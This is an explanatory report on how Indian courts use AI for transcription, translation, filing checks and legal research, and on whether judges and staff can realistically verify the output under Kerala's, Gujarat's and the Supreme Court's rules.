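# Human oversight of AI in Indian courts and the digital skills of judges and court staff

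## Indian courts, their AI tools and what it takes for a person to check a machine

Courts in India use artificial intelligence (AI) to transcribe hearings, translate judgments, check new filings for defects and search case law. Judges still decide the cases. In December 2025, while hearing a petition for the regulation of AI in the judicial system, Chief Justice Surya Kant repeated the promise that AI would never overpower judicial decision-making, according to News On AIR's *Supreme Court assures Judges exercising “Utmost Caution” on use of AI* (2025). This kind of human control is usually called "human-in-the-loop".

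Most of the tools come from eCourts, a government programme that has been computerising Indian courts since 2007. Its third phase began in 2023 with a budget of ₹7,210 crore (a crore is ten million), according to the Press Information Bureau's *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026). A minister told Parliament in July 2026 that ₹53.57 crore of that, less than one per cent, is for emerging technologies including AI, as reported in IANS's *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026). Other tools come from outside government. Adalat AI, a transcription program from a non-profit of the same name, was running in more than 4,000 courts by March 2026, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *India* (2026).

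### The courts and who runs them

The Supreme Court in New Delhi is the final court of appeal, and its rulings on points of law bind every other court in the country. The 25 High Courts below it each cover one or more states or territories. Each High Court oversees a district judiciary, the trial courts that hear most Indian cases. Judges of these trial courts are called judicial officers. Tribunals are specialised bodies outside this hierarchy that each decide disputes in one field, such as insolvency or tax, and some have their own appeal body.

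The Supreme Court is roughly the head of India's court system for appeals, but the High Courts run the trial courts. Under Article 227 of the Constitution of India, *Power of superintendence over all courts by the High Court*, each High Court supervises the courts and tribunals in its territory, except military ones. It may issue general rules for how they work, provided that the rules fit existing law and the state's Governor approves them. Under Article 235, *Control over subordinate courts*, the High Court also decides on postings, promotions and leave for judges below the rank of district judge.

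The choice of AI tools for trial courts rests mostly with the High Courts. The Supreme Court's eCommittee sets policy for eCourts and the High Courts carry it out, with room for local variation. The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026*, released for comment on 3 June 2026, follows the same pattern. The Chief Justice of each High Court would decide when the rules take effect there. The Hindi news outlet Jagran still described the rules as a draft on 24 November 2026.

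### Who does the work

The judge hears the evidence, rules on it and dictates orders. A stenographer types the orders and, in a trial court, often the deposition, which is the written record of what a witness says. Depositions matter on appeal because the appeal judges normally read them instead of hearing the witness.

*White Paper on AI* (Bhaskar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Supreme Court's research centre, explains that trial courts work in regional languages and the appellate courts mainly in English. Courts therefore need translators to put a Tamil deposition into English before a judge in New Delhi can use it, and then to put the judgment into Tamil before the losing party can read it.

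The registry is the court's office. Its staff register cases, draw up the daily list of hearings, send out summonses and keep the records. They also check each new filing for defects, such as a missing annexure or an incomplete affidavit. The staff don't decide cases, but a defective petition can wait weeks before a judge sees it.

### Four tasks for the software

The draft regulations list eleven permissible uses of AI, including chatbots for litigants and the removal of names from published judgments. Four tasks matter most for human checking because their output feeds into what a judge reads or signs. One of these is searching for precedents, which are earlier judgments that a court follows or cites as authority.

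| Task | What the software produces | What a person can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Text of arguments, testimony or dictation | The audio recording |
| Translation | A judgment, order or pleading in another language | The original text |
| Filing checks | A list of likely defects in a new petition | The petition itself and the court's filing rules |
| Legal research | Precedents, extracts and summaries | The judgment in a law report or an official database |

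Officially, people have a role in the use of each tool. According to the Press Information Bureau, people do the final validation of transcripts, court committees oversee translations, registry officials still make the substantive checks on filings, and the research tools have no part in recommending outcomes.

Some of the comparisons in the right-hand column are harder to make than others, though. Without a recording, a person can check a transcript of what a witness said only against memory. The original of a translation remains available, but only someone who reads both languages can compare the two.

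Software used for filing checks and research can also miss things. A registry officer can confirm a defect that the software flagged by turning to the page, but to find one it missed, she has to go through the whole petition, which is the job the court wanted the software to shorten. Similarly, a judge can look up every precedent on a list without learning whether the list left out a contrary ruling.

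Judges and staff also use AI that no court has approved. *AI for Justice* (2026), a report by DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab for the United Nations Development Programme, based partly on interviews with judges and registry staff, calls this "shadow AI", meaning use without the knowledge or permission of one's superiors. According to the report, many judges and court staff are experimenting with mostly free tools, without training or guidelines and often without knowing the risks. Some judges have been open about their use. Bhaskar and colleagues mention one judge of the Punjab and Haryana High Court who asked ChatGPT for background on bail law, and another who used it to understand a satellite positioning technology in a property dispute. They regard these as cautious experiments that stayed clear of the decision itself. That may be fair for the disclosed uses, but it is little evidence about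 undisclosed ones, which leave no trace for a supervisor to review.

### Why wrong output looks right

A hallucination is plausible AI output that is false or invented, such as a judgment that does not exist. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, build text from statistical patterns in the material they learned from. Legal citations follow a regular pattern of two party names, a year, a law report and a page number, so a model can produce a correctly formatted citation for a case that does not exist. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab point to a second cause, which is training that rewards a model for giving some answer rather than indicating that the question is beyond its ability.

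The definition in the Supreme Court of India's draft covers both invented law and false statements about real law, which are probably harder to catch. A judge who searches a good database for an invented case will find nothing and grow suspicious. If the case is real but the summary is wrong, she will find the case and learn of the error only by reading the judgment.

### Three things inside one phrase

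In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must review the AI's output, make the final decision and take responsibility for it. Writers on Indian courts emphasize different parts of this definition. Bhaskar and colleagues use the term to mean that final responsibility and accountability rest with judges and lawyers, and they treat verification as a separate principle. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab define it as people reviewing and refining outputs, but don't mention who decides or who is responsible for the result. The draft regulations include both review and final authority.

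The phrase thus conflates having the final say, bearing the blame and detecting errors. A rule can settle the first two by providing that only a judge may sign an order and that the judge answers for its contents. Detection, however, depends on what a particular person notices at the time. A rule can require verification, the comparison of an output with an independent source, but it cannot guarantee that the comparison happens or that it works.

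Suppose a witness in a murder trial says "I did not see him at the well", and the transcription software drops the "not". The judge is dealing with a lawyer's objection and misses it. In the evening she reads through eleven pages of testimony, finds them clear and grammatical, and signs. She had the power to correct the line or throw out the transcript, and she bears the blame because she signed the record. But nothing on the page could have helped her detect the error, because the evidence of it was in what the witness said aloud.

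People may look harder for mistakes if they will be held responsible for them, but they still need a recording to check and time to listen to it.

Justice Pratibha Singh of the Delhi High Court described a real failure of this kind at a conference in November 2026, according to Bar & Bench's *Develop dedicated AI platforms for courts to protect confidentiality*. A tax department had cited four or five judicial decisions in an order, and three of them were fictitious. The department had the power to make the order and had to answer for it in court, but it still included the fictitious decisions. The High Court set the order aside. Singh gave the example to warn against blind reliance on AI for legal research.

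### Five conditions for an effective check

The judge in the murder trial would have needed five things, which apply to the other three tasks as much as to transcription.

1. Access to an independent source. The checker needs something that the machine did not produce. Bhaskar and colleagues advise users never to verify the output of one generative AI tool with another, which is sensible, as two models trained on similar text can share a mistake. The Supreme Court's own judgments are free to search on its e-SCR portal, so an invented Supreme Court case should be fairly easy to expose. Other law is more scattered. India still has no single authoritative database of statutes, amendments and judgments in a consistent machine-readable form, as DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab note.

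2. The skill to use that source. Checking a translation takes someone who knows both languages and the legal terms in each. Checking a precedent takes someone who will read the judgment and can tell whether it supports the point, which is more than confirming that it exists.

3. Time. Three hours of testimony take about three hours to check in full against the audio. Courts with tens of millions of pending cases took up these tools to save time, and a thorough check gives much of the saving back. Spot checks are cheaper, but they will miss a single dropped word more often than not.

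4. Authority to reject the output. A judge has this over her own orders. A stenographer or a junior registry official may not have it over a tool that the court has installed. Even a judge's authority has limits: she can correct a line of a transcript, but she may have no power to stop using a program that her High Court has ordered her to use, and for most trial judges the same High Court decides on promotions. Whether this has ever kept anyone quiet is unknown. It is a reason to ask who can say no to a tool, as well as who can say no to a sentence.

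5. A reason to look. Something has to prompt the check, whether a rule, an objection from the other side or a feeling that a passage is odd. Bhaskar and colleagues offer a list of warning signs, including unfamiliar cases, strange citation styles and sudden shifts in tone. These help with clumsy output. They do nothing about a missing "not". And a tool that is nearly always right gives its user less and less cause to doubt it, which feeds what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm* raises this worry about Indian judges working under heavy caseloads.

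A check can fail on any one of these, even if the others are strong. More training would not have helped the judge in the murder trial, who understood the language and had full authority to correct the page. If the court kept a recording, she had no reason to play it and probably no time. If it kept none, she had no way to check the page.

### Good with computers, new to AI

The second condition, skill, includes both digital literacy and AI literacy, and the difference matters for training. Digital literacy is the ability to use computers, databases and court software at work. The first phase of eCourts, from 2007 to 2015, aimed to build this ability by teaching registry staff digital workflows, data entry and new software. AI literacy is knowing what an AI tool can and cannot do, how it fails and how to test its output.

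Experience with court databases does not automatically prepare a person to check an AI tool's output, and in one respect it can mislead. Database users learn to expect that a search will either find a record or come back empty, but a chatbot will usually produce an answer whether or not a record exists.

Suppose a judge types his own orders, signs them digitally and can pull up the history of any case in his court within seconds. He asks a chatbot for rulings on a point of property law and gets five. He then asks the same chatbot whether all five are genuine, gets a confident yes, and cites them. His digital literacy is excellent and he saw the need for a check, but he did not know that the second answer came from the same process as the first and so was no evidence for it.

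Singh's office tested a chatbot's answer in a trademark suit over luxury shoes, *Christian Louboutin v The Shoe Boutique*. A lawyer had relied on a ChatGPT answer to show that the brand was the best known for spiked shoes. Her office reworded the prompt and asked again, and Bar & Bench reports that the tool then named other companies. The test required no programming or special software, only the knowledge that a chatbot's answer can depend on how the question is phrased. The court rejected the ChatGPT response as a basis for deciding questions of fact or law.

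## Kerala's rules for district judges and its machine transcription of testimony

Kerala was the first Indian state to give its trial judges written rules on AI. Its High Court issued the *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District Judiciary* on 19 July 2025, according to Madhyamam's *Kerala HC issues policy prohibiting AI in judicial decision-making*. The policy requires trial judges to treat AI output with extreme caution, but ten weeks later the High Court ordered that they normally use Adalat AI to record witness testimony.

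### What trial judges may and may not do

The policy covers judicial officers and the employees, interns and law clerks who work with them. Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI* lists the policy's ten guidelines.

Kerala's best-known rule for district judges bans them from using AI to arrive at any finding, relief, order or judgment, because responsibility for the content of an order lies fully with the judge. The ban is easy to apply to a judge who pastes the facts of a case into a chatbot and asks who should win. It is harder to apply to one who asks for a summary of two hundred pages of evidence and then decides alone, because the AI has already selected the facts she will weigh. The ban doesn't cover machine transcription of testimony, since transcribing makes no finding, even though the judge's findings will rest on the transcript.

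To keep names and privileged communications confidential, judges and staff should also avoid cloud-based services such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek unless the High Court or the Supreme Court has approved them. Approval matters more than where the software runs, as Adalat AI also runs on remote servers, though encrypted ones inside India, according to the company's account in Stanford Law School's *Adalat AI* (2025). Judges and staff may use even an approved tool only for the purpose for which the court supplied it, so a judge may not use a transcription program for anything else.

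The duty to check is most explicit for legal citations and references, which judicial officers must verify "meticulously" even when an approved tool supplied them. The duty also covers case-law databases that use AI to generate, summarise or fine-tune results. That seems wise, because a judge is less likely to doubt a database she has used for years than a chatbot.

Either a qualified translator or a judge must verify AI translations. Kerala's courts have translated more than 317 High Court judgments and 5,136 district court judgments into Malayalam, the state's language, with a government-built tool called Anuvadini, according to Madhyamam's *Kerala HC, District courts use AI tool for Malayalam Translation of Judgments*. A team of three nominated judges carried out the work. If those three had compared every translation with its original themselves, each would have read about 1,800 judgments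 in both languages, so presumably they had help or checked only a sample.

The policy's requirements for transcripts are less clear. Rizwan (2025), in *Can AI Comprehend The Complexities Of Indian Courtrooms?*, reports that judicial officers must meticulously verify every transcript. In Bar and Bench's list, meticulous verification applies to citations and references, which would leave transcripts under the general advice to be cautious. Neither account gives a method for checking transcripts, such as listening to part of the audio.

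The guidelines also require courts to keep a detailed audit of every instance of AI use, noting the tool and how a person verified the output. Anyone who notices an error in an approved tool must report it to the Principal District Court, and the Principal District Judge must forward the report to the High Court's IT department for a safety review.

The audit is probably the most demanding of the ten rules. A judge who hears six witnesses and runs a dozen searches on an AI-assisted database would have to make eighteen entries that day, each with a note on how someone checked the output. Few courts are likely to keep this up in full. They would probably fall back on a standard phrase such as "verified by the court", which would satisfy an inspector but not show whether the check found any errors.

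Judges and staff must attend training on the ethical, legal, technical and practical aspects of AI. Violations can lead to disciplinary action, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District Judiciary*, an entry in a Colombian university's catalogue of AI rules. This is a serious threat to a trial judge because the High Court that wrote the policy also controls her career. The catalogue lists no official web link to the policy and links to a copy on a news site's server, so a litigant who wants to know what checks a judge must make would have to search for it.

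### Why the High Court left itself out

These rules do not bind the judges of the High Court, partly for constitutional reasons. The articles that put the trial courts under a High Court give it no comparable power over its own members. A High Court judge holds a constitutional office, and removing her requires a vote of both houses of Parliament. Her colleagues could discipline a magistrate for using ChatGPT, but they cannot discipline her in the same way.

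That explains why the threat of punishment applies only to the trial courts, but not fully why the guidelines themselves do. The High Court's judges could have agreed to follow the same guidelines, and the Chief Justice has authority over the High Court's staff.

The policy's reasons for caution about AI also apply to the High Court. The Leaflet's *What is the Kerala HC's new AI policy all about?* quotes the policy's warning that indiscriminate use of AI could violate privacy, put data at risk and erode trust in judicial decisions. High Court judges handle the same confidential papers on appeal, and their errors do more damage because trial courts across the state must follow their rulings.

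The Punjab and Haryana High Court judge who asked ChatGPT for background on bail law would have violated the policy if he had been a magistrate in Kerala, but the policy would not have applied to him if he had been a judge of the Kerala High Court.

### From the witness box to the signed page

Adalat AI was created to address a shortage of typists. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, its co-founder Utkarsh Saxena, a Supreme Court lawyer, built the first version in the summer of 2023 after seeing judges in rural areas without stenographers do the typing themselves. ThePrint's *4000 Indian courts have done away with typing* describes a judge in Patna, Bihar, who had neither a stenographer nor a deposition writer. He wrote testimony by hand in Hindi, though he had trained mostly in English. A colleague used to call him several times a day to ask what an old deposition said. Any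 fair assessment of machine transcription has to compare it with records that judges type or write themselves, as well as with the work of a good stenographer.

Judges in Kerala used to write depositions by hand, dictate them in open court, or have a typist take them down under their direction, according to Bar and Bench's *Kerala High Court mandates all courts in State to adopt AI tool*. The High Court began piloting an AI transcription tool on 1 February 2025 in four trial courts in Ernakulam district. One is a sessions court that tries cases of sexual violence against women and children, according to Live Law's *Kerala High Court Makes AI-Based Transcription Tool Mandatory* (2025). The others were another sessions court that also hears motor accident claims, a civil court and a magistrate's court. A memorandum of 27 September made the tool mandatory in all the state's trial courts from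 1 November.

When a witness testifies in Malayalam at a criminal trial in one of these courts, a microphone picks up the speech and the text appears on the judge's screen. Moneylife's *Kerala Becomes 1st State To Make AI-based Witness Recording Mandatory* (2025) reports that the system has a legal speech model for Malayalam and English. The High Court also launched a Malayalam glossary of 6,375 legal terms on the day the mandate began, according to Onmanorama's *Kerala HC launches Malayalam legal glossary, voice-to-text platform to record witness statements* (2025). The glossary should help with legal vocabulary, but it won't help much with everyday testimony such as a shopkeeper's account of a road accident.

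The four directions that Bar and Bench lists from the memorandum don't specify whether the machine should transcribe the witness directly or the judge repeating each answer, as she used to do for a typist. If the judge repeats the answers, everyone in the room hears her version before it goes on record, and a lawyer can object at once. Transcribing the witness directly means the judge can't paraphrase the answers badly, but nobody hears the written version unless someone reads it out.

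The judge is the first person to read the draft, and often the only one. ThePrint reports that the judge in Patna, who now uses Adalat AI, skims the text, makes some corrections and is done. Where a court has typists, they can help. N.G. Dinesh, a judge who serves as the Karnataka High Court's registrar for computers, told ThePrint that when judges there dictate, the tool saves the audio, so typists can review and correct the transcript later without going back to the judge's chamber. For depositions in Kerala, the listed directions don't require courts to replay the audio or to keep it for a set period.

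The trade publication Elets eGov reports that a screen in the witness box will let witnesses review their statements before signing. This would be the best safeguard in the process, but neither the four listed directions nor other accounts of the rollout mention it. Even without a screen, India's code of criminal procedure already requires the court in serious criminal cases to read the completed deposition to the witness, in the presence of the accused or his lawyer, and to correct it if necessary. How well this works depends on how carefully a busy court does it.

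After the court has recorded, endorsed and signed the deposition, staff upload it to the District Court Case Management System. Parties and lawyers can then open it on their own dashboards, but anyone who spots a mistake there has to ask the court to change a signed record. The memorandum postponed uploading until the upload facility was ready. *Kerala High Court's District Court Case Management System Wins National Award* (MJ, 2026) reports that the system has since won a gold award in India's national e-governance awards.

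When the tool fails, a court may seek approval to use another platform, provided that the High Court's IT directorate has cleared it. The clearance requirement protects confidentiality, but seeking approval is awkward if the internet drops while a witness is testifying. Some courts presumably go back to typing. According to DhanamOnline's *Kerala to make AI transcription mandatory in all courts from November 1*, the monthly district reports include the number of courts still recording by hand, which suggests that the High Court expected some to do so. Failures can also go unnoticed, and one trainer told ThePrint about a judge who spoke into the microphone without realising that his computer was offline.

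### Who measured the accuracy and the time saved

No independent source has published an error rate for Adalat AI in Kerala's courts. Most of the available figures come from the company and its supporters, including DRK Foundation, a funder that credits the tool with greatly shortening cases.

| Claim | Who made it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent accuracy | Adalat AI's chief legal officer, to ThePrint | A training session for judges in Karnataka |
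| Accuracy testing in nine states over nine months | Moneylife, which gives no result | No published method |
| Case timelines shorter by up to 50 per cent | The company, as reported by Rizwan | No published method |
| Case timelines shorter by 30 to 50 per cent | DRK Foundation | No published method |
| Eight cases disposed of in a day, up from four | The judge in Patna, to ThePrint | His own court |

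The 95 per cent figure comes from the company's officer, who was recalling a demonstration in Karnataka, where the main language is Kannada. He said the system stayed 95 per cent accurate even when sceptical judges spoke fast and mixed in legal terms to try to cause errors, but he didn't mention any count of errors. ThePrint also reports that in the first trials in Kerala, the system didn't fully recognise Malayalam and produced transcripts full of errors. The company then released an updated Malayalam version, and the High Court's approval followed. The updated version may well be much better, but no public figure shows by how much.

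If the 95 per cent accuracy figure is right and refers to words, a deposition of 3,000 words would contain about 150 wrong ones. Most would be harmless, such as a misspelt street name or a missing "the". But a missing "not" could reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a word count gives it the same weight as a missing "the". A more useful measure for a court would be the number of errors per deposition that change what the witness said.

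The claimed time savings of 30 to 50 per cent are even harder to interpret. Indian cases often take years, and DRK Foundation dates the tool's launch to 2024, so there has hardly been time to follow a fair sample of cases from filing to judgment. The figure probably describes one stage of the work, or a projection. DRK Foundation also expected the tool to cover half of India's courts by the end of 2025. After Kerala had announced its mandate, The Tribune reported Saxena's figure for the tool's coverage, which was 4,000 courtrooms, or one-fifth of the country's district courts.

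The Patna judge's account is more believable because it is specific. He says he stopped writing everything by hand and got through twice as many cases. But this is one man's recollection, and we can't tell from it whether his transcripts were accurate.

Leah Verghese, a lawyer at the research organisation DAKSH, told Rizwan that Indian courts have no formal framework for assessing such tools. Courts often choose them informally and rely on long pilots instead of systematic evaluation. Many tools are free, which can leave a court dependent on the supplier if it has no right to audit the product. In Kerala, the September memorandum directs courts to send issues and training requests straight to the supplier, Adalat AI, with a copy to the High Court's eCourt cell. Under the July policy, errors go through the Principal District Judge to the IT department. A judge who finds a wrong word could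 reasonably follow either route, so nobody will have a full count of errors unless somebody combines the two sets of reports.

### One missing ending

Verghese has warned that a transcription tool might mistake the name "Noel" for "no". A tool could also miss a negative, which is especially easy to imagine in Malayalam, where "not" is often part of the verb. *Kandu* means "saw" and *kandilla* means "did not see".

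Suppose the shopkeeper is a witness in a hit-and-run trial. The accused admits owning the car but says someone else was driving. The shopkeeper testifies that he heard the crash, ran outside and saw the car pull away, but did not see the driver. If the software writes *kandu* ("saw") for *kandilla* ("did not see"), the transcript will wrongly record him as an eyewitness to who was driving, the main question in the trial.

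The shopkeeper is the person most likely to catch this, because he knows what he saw. He may well object if he reads the deposition slowly on a screen, or if a clerk reads it aloud at a normal pace. But he has never been in court before, the judge has six more witnesses waiting, and the text looks official. He may also listen only for the parts he was nervous about.

The defence lawyer has the strongest motive to catch the error, but she also has a reason to move on. "I did not see the driver" is the answer she wanted, and a sensible cross-examiner doesn't ask a witness to repeat a good answer in case he changes it. So she asks no follow-up questions about the driver's face or clothes, and nothing else in the transcript contradicts the wrong verb. If the shopkeeper had really claimed to see the driver, she would have questioned him at length, leaving many clues in the record to what he said.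 When an error of this kind hurts the defence most, the rest of the transcript is therefore unlikely to reveal it.

The prosecutor heard the answer too. She has a duty to the court, and many prosecutors would point out the mistake, but it helps her case and she has little reason to reread that line.

If a witness says *kandilla* ("did not see") and the software writes *kandu* ("saw"), the judge can catch the error if she is looking at the screen when the word appears. When she skims the draft later, the sentence will read normally. She might still remember the answer if she reads the draft the same afternoon, but by the time she writes the judgment, perhaps months later, she will probably trust the transcript over her memory.

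The typist, if the court has one, could check the line in a few seconds by playing the recording, but nobody has doubted the line. Magzter quotes Suvigya Awasthy, a partner at an Indian law firm, who expects AI transcription to shift lawyers' effort from taking notes to analysis, strategy and "rapid verification". That may happen, but a lawyer who stops taking notes also gives up the only record of the answer that the machine didn't make.

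If everyone misses a transcription error, the last good chance to catch it comes when the defence lawyer opens the signed deposition on her dashboard to prepare her closing argument. She may remember the witness's answer differently and tell the judge. If the court has kept the audio, they can check the recording. Otherwise, the judge has to weigh the lawyer's memory against the signed record.

A human typist, or a judge writing quickly by hand, could make the same mistake, and the machine may well make fewer such errors than they did. Kerala could check this with fairly little work. The officers who report on each district every month could pick one recorded hour at random, have someone who did not work on the case compare it with the signed deposition, and count the differences that change the meaning. Across the state's fourteen districts, this would take fourteen hours of listening a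 month, plus the time to write up the results. According to DhanamOnline, the reports currently track how many courts use the tool, which shows whether courts are following the order but not how accurate the record is.

### Training and usage records in practice

Kerala's courts may have audited their AI use, but no audit is public, and neither are the monthly district reports. Some of the audits' contents would be confidential, and the guidelines, as Bar and Bench lists them, don't require anyone to publish the audits. But the High Court could release totals without naming a case, such as how many errors courts reported in a year and how many of those changed the meaning of testimony.

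There is a little more evidence on training, and it is not very encouraging. The Kerala Judicial Academy, which trains the state's judges, listed twelve events in the twelve weeks after the policy came out, on subjects from succession law to stress management. None had AI in its title, and the only eCourts course was for prosecutors. Earlier in 2025 the academy had run many eCourts courses for judges and staff, and refreshers on cyber law and digital evidence, but none of these had AI in the title either.

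This is weak evidence that no training took place. A course on eCourts may include an hour on AI, the High Court can run its own sessions, and the list ends before transcription became mandatory in November. Later evidence is equally inconclusive. The *e-Committee Newsletter, January 2026* (e-Committee, Supreme Court of India, 2026) lists eCourts training at the Kerala academy on its contents page, and the *e-Committee Newsletter, May 2026* (e-Committee, Supreme Court of India, 2026) lists "Specialized Staff Training" in Kerala, but neither heading mentions AI.

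Much of the teaching probably comes from Adalat AI itself. The company said at Stanford that its lawyers provide training in basic digital and AI literacy as well as in the tool, and ThePrint reports that courts using the tool have WhatsApp groups where judges can put questions to the company's staff. This practical help may be the most useful kind for judges who, in one trainer's words, "didn't even know how to update Google Chrome". But a supplier has an interest in judges feeling comfortable with its product, so someone else should teach them to distrust it and show them its worst mistakes in Malayalam.

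### Gujarat's policy

The High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, was the second High Court to adopt an AI policy, according to the professional news site TaxGuru. It launched the policy at a conference of district judges on 4 and 5 April 2026, according to the *e-Committee Newsletter, April 2026* (2026), published by the e-Committee of the Supreme Court of India. The newsletter calls it the "AI Policy for the Gujarat Judiciary", a broader name than Kerala's, which refers only to the district judiciary. Gujarat's name could cover High Court judges too, but it doesn't show whether they have accepted the rules for themselves.

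The Gujarat and Kerala policies cover similar topics but organise them differently. TaxGuru's list of contents for the Gujarat policy has separate headings for permitted and prohibited uses. In Kerala's guidelines, judges must infer most permitted uses from the restrictions. The guidelines most clearly permit AI for routine administrative tasks such as scheduling, under human supervision at all times.

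Gujarat has a section headed "verification and accuracy requirements". Kerala covers verification across its guidelines on citations, translations and audits, which is why there is doubt about transcripts. A single section makes it easier to set one standard for every kind of output, but under a general duty to verify, a judge would still have to decide how much of the audio to play.

Gujarat also puts human supervision and personal accountability under one heading, and the consequences of violation under the next. Kerala makes the judge fully responsible for her orders. That works well for a judgment, which has one author, but more people handle a deposition. If a typist corrected the draft and the judge signed it after a quick look, Kerala's guidelines don't specify what the typist is responsible for. A rule that holds whoever did the supervising accountable could close that gap if it names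 the person responsible for each task.

Other High Courts now have a reason to wait before writing their own policies, because the Supreme Court released draft national regulations two months after Gujarat's launch. The draft includes a rule on certifying transcripts, which Kerala's ten guidelines lack.

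## The Supreme Court's own tools for translation, filing checks and legal research

The Supreme Court had been using AI for several years before it drafted rules for other courts. In November 2019 it launched SUVAS, a program that translates judgments from English, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. It has since added machine transcription of some hearings, a tool that checks new filings for defects, and two legal research tools, SUPACE and LegRAA. Neither the Court nor the government has published an accuracy test for any of these five tools.

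The Press Information Bureau's *The Digital Transformation of the Indian Judiciary* (2026), dated 7 August, lists most of the Supreme Court's tools (translation, transcription, LegRAA and the defect tool) among projects "under pilot testing". That is an odd description of translation and transcription, since the Court has put more than 83,000 machine-translated judgments on a public website and has been transcribing hearings since February 2023.

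| Tool | What it does | Status in late 2026 | Who checks the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUVAS | Translates judgments from English | In use, though officially a pilot | Paid vetters, under committees of judges |
| Filing-defect tool | Flags likely defects in new petitions | Pilot with 200 lawyers | The filing lawyer and registry staff |
| SUPACE | Pulls facts and precedents out of a case file | Experimental | The judge or a law clerk |
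| LegRAA | Writes summaries and lists precedents | Pilot | The judge or a law clerk |
| Hearing transcription | Turns oral argument into text | In use, though officially a pilot | Staff whom official accounts don't identify |

### How a machine draft becomes a published translation

English is the language of the Supreme Court and, by default, of the High Courts. With the President's consent, a state's Governor can authorise its High Court to use Hindi or the state's official language, and four High Courts may use Hindi on that basis, according to the Ministry of Law and Justice's *Use of local language in courts* (2024), a written reply to Parliament. A farmer from Tamil Nadu who wins a land case in the Supreme Court may therefore be unable to read the judgment.

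The Supreme Court's registry works with the National Informatics Centre, the government's IT agency, to produce machine translations of judgments. A human vetter checks each draft against the English original and corrects it before it goes onto the e-SCR portal. A committee under a Supreme Court judge monitors the programme, and each High Court has a similar committee for translation into its own state's language. The committees give directions and look for translators.

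The vetters are retired judicial officers, translators and advocates, according to the Ministry of Law and Justice's *Use of AI for Translation of Judicial Proceedings* (2024). The Delhi District Courts noted in a 2023 circular that the Supreme Court had asked High Courts to form panels that also included serving district judges and trainees at the judicial academies. A retired judge who heard cases in Hindi for thirty years is well suited to this work and has seen far more of the law than a trainee who may know Hindi just as well. In its replies to Parliament, the ministry doesn't mention a language test for vetters or say how many there are.

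The Court pays vetters ₹100 for each page of the English original. A vetter who compares every sentence, at perhaps fifteen minutes a page, earns ₹400 an hour, while one who skims the Hindi and corrects whatever sounds wrong might take three minutes a page and earn ₹2,000 an hour. Many retired judges would check carefully out of professional pride, but the fee rewards skimming, and the ministry does not mention a second reader who would notice it.

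### How many judgments, and how fast

In 2023 the Chief Justice wanted about 36,000 judgments in Hindi before 26 November, according to the Delhi District Courts. If a judgment averages ten pages and comparing the translation with the original takes fifteen minutes a page, checking them all in full would take 90,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 45 people. The Court may have found enough people, but without a figure for the size of the panels, outsiders cannot tell whether the vetters had time to read everything.

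By 27 September 2024 the portal held 36,302 translations into Hindi and 37,661 into seventeen other languages, according to the Ministry of Law and Justice. The spread was very uneven:

| Language | Supreme Court judgments available, September 2024 |
|---|---|
| Hindi | 36,302 |
| Punjabi | 21,183 |
| Malayalam | 2,575 |
| Tamil | 2,559 |
| Marathi | 2,479 |
| Gujarati | 2,305 |
| Kannada | 1,942 |
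| Telugu | 1,579 |
| Urdu | 1,321 |
| Bengali | 989 |
| Eight other languages together | 729 |

Hindi and Punjabi made up 78 per cent of the total. Kashmiri, one of the eighteen languages, had a single judgment. The software can presumably draft Tamil about as quickly as Punjabi, so the differences between languages probably reflect how many vetters each High Court found, or how much correction the drafts needed.

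These figures count translations, so a judgment available in three languages counts three times. Bhaskar and colleagues report that SUVAS helped translate about 36,000 judgments into nineteen languages in 2023 alone, but that number appears to be the total for Hindi. The latest official count, from March 2025, is over 83,000 translations, 36,344 of them in Hindi, and the Press Information Bureau was still using it in August 2026. In the six months before that count, the Court added only 42 translations in Hindi and about 9,000 in other languages. It apparently did nearly all of its Hindi translation in one concentrated effort and then worked mostly on other languages.

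High Courts also translate their own judgments, and one has gone much faster. The Allahabad High Court, in the northern state of Uttar Pradesh, had 8,338 of its judgments in Hindi in September 2024. It reached 100,000 (one lakh) in October 2026 with AI assistance, according to LiveLaw's *Allahabad High Court Makes 1 Lakh Judgments Available In Hindi* (2026). If the two totals count the same kind of judgment, the court added more than 120 a day, weekends included. At ten pages a judgment and fifteen minutes a page, as assumed above, vetting them in full would take about forty people working eight hours a day, every day, for two years. High Court judgments may be shorter, and a practised vetter may need less time for an easy page. Still, a court that publishes at this speed should be able to show how many people read the drafts.

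### "Leave granted"

Justice K.V. Viswanathan of the Supreme Court described the best-documented mistranslation at an arbitration conference in Gujarat on 3 September 2026. His first judgment at the Court opened, as many of its judgments do, with the words "leave granted", and he recalled looking up the Hindi version. Thyagarajan and Joshi (2026), in *‘Leave granted’ became ‘Chutti swikriti’*, report that in the AI translation the phrase meant that the litigant's holiday had been approved. It actually means that the Court has agreed to hear a full appeal and so must give the parties a reasoned judgment. The Court can refuse leave without giving reasons.

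They don't name the software or mention whether a vetter had seen the text, so the story is good evidence that a machine can get a very common legal phrase wrong, but weaker evidence that the vetting failed.

The error is also fairly harmless, because a reader who finds a holiday in the first line of a land dispute knows that something has gone wrong. A mistranslation that makes sense would be worse. When a court writes that "the appeal is allowed", the person who appealed has won, but a literal Hindi version could read as "the appeal is permitted", as if she were now free to bring one. A retired judge would probably correct that without thinking, but a translator with no legal background might miss it, since both versions are good Hindi and the wrong one matches the dictionary.

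The Blavatnik School of Government reports that SUVAS produced inaccurate translations during its development because the regional languages lacked a shared legal vocabulary. The Bar Council of India, which regulates lawyers, has been working on a common vocabulary. Until courts adopt one, two competent vetters can correct the same phrase in different ways, and a reader who compares two judgments may think the law differs between them.

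### Who bears the risk of a bad translation

Each translated ruling carries a disclaimer that the Supreme Court is not responsible for mistakes in the translation. The English text remains the judgment. By contrast, when a High Court gives a judgment in Hindi, the law requires it to attach an English translation issued under its own authority.

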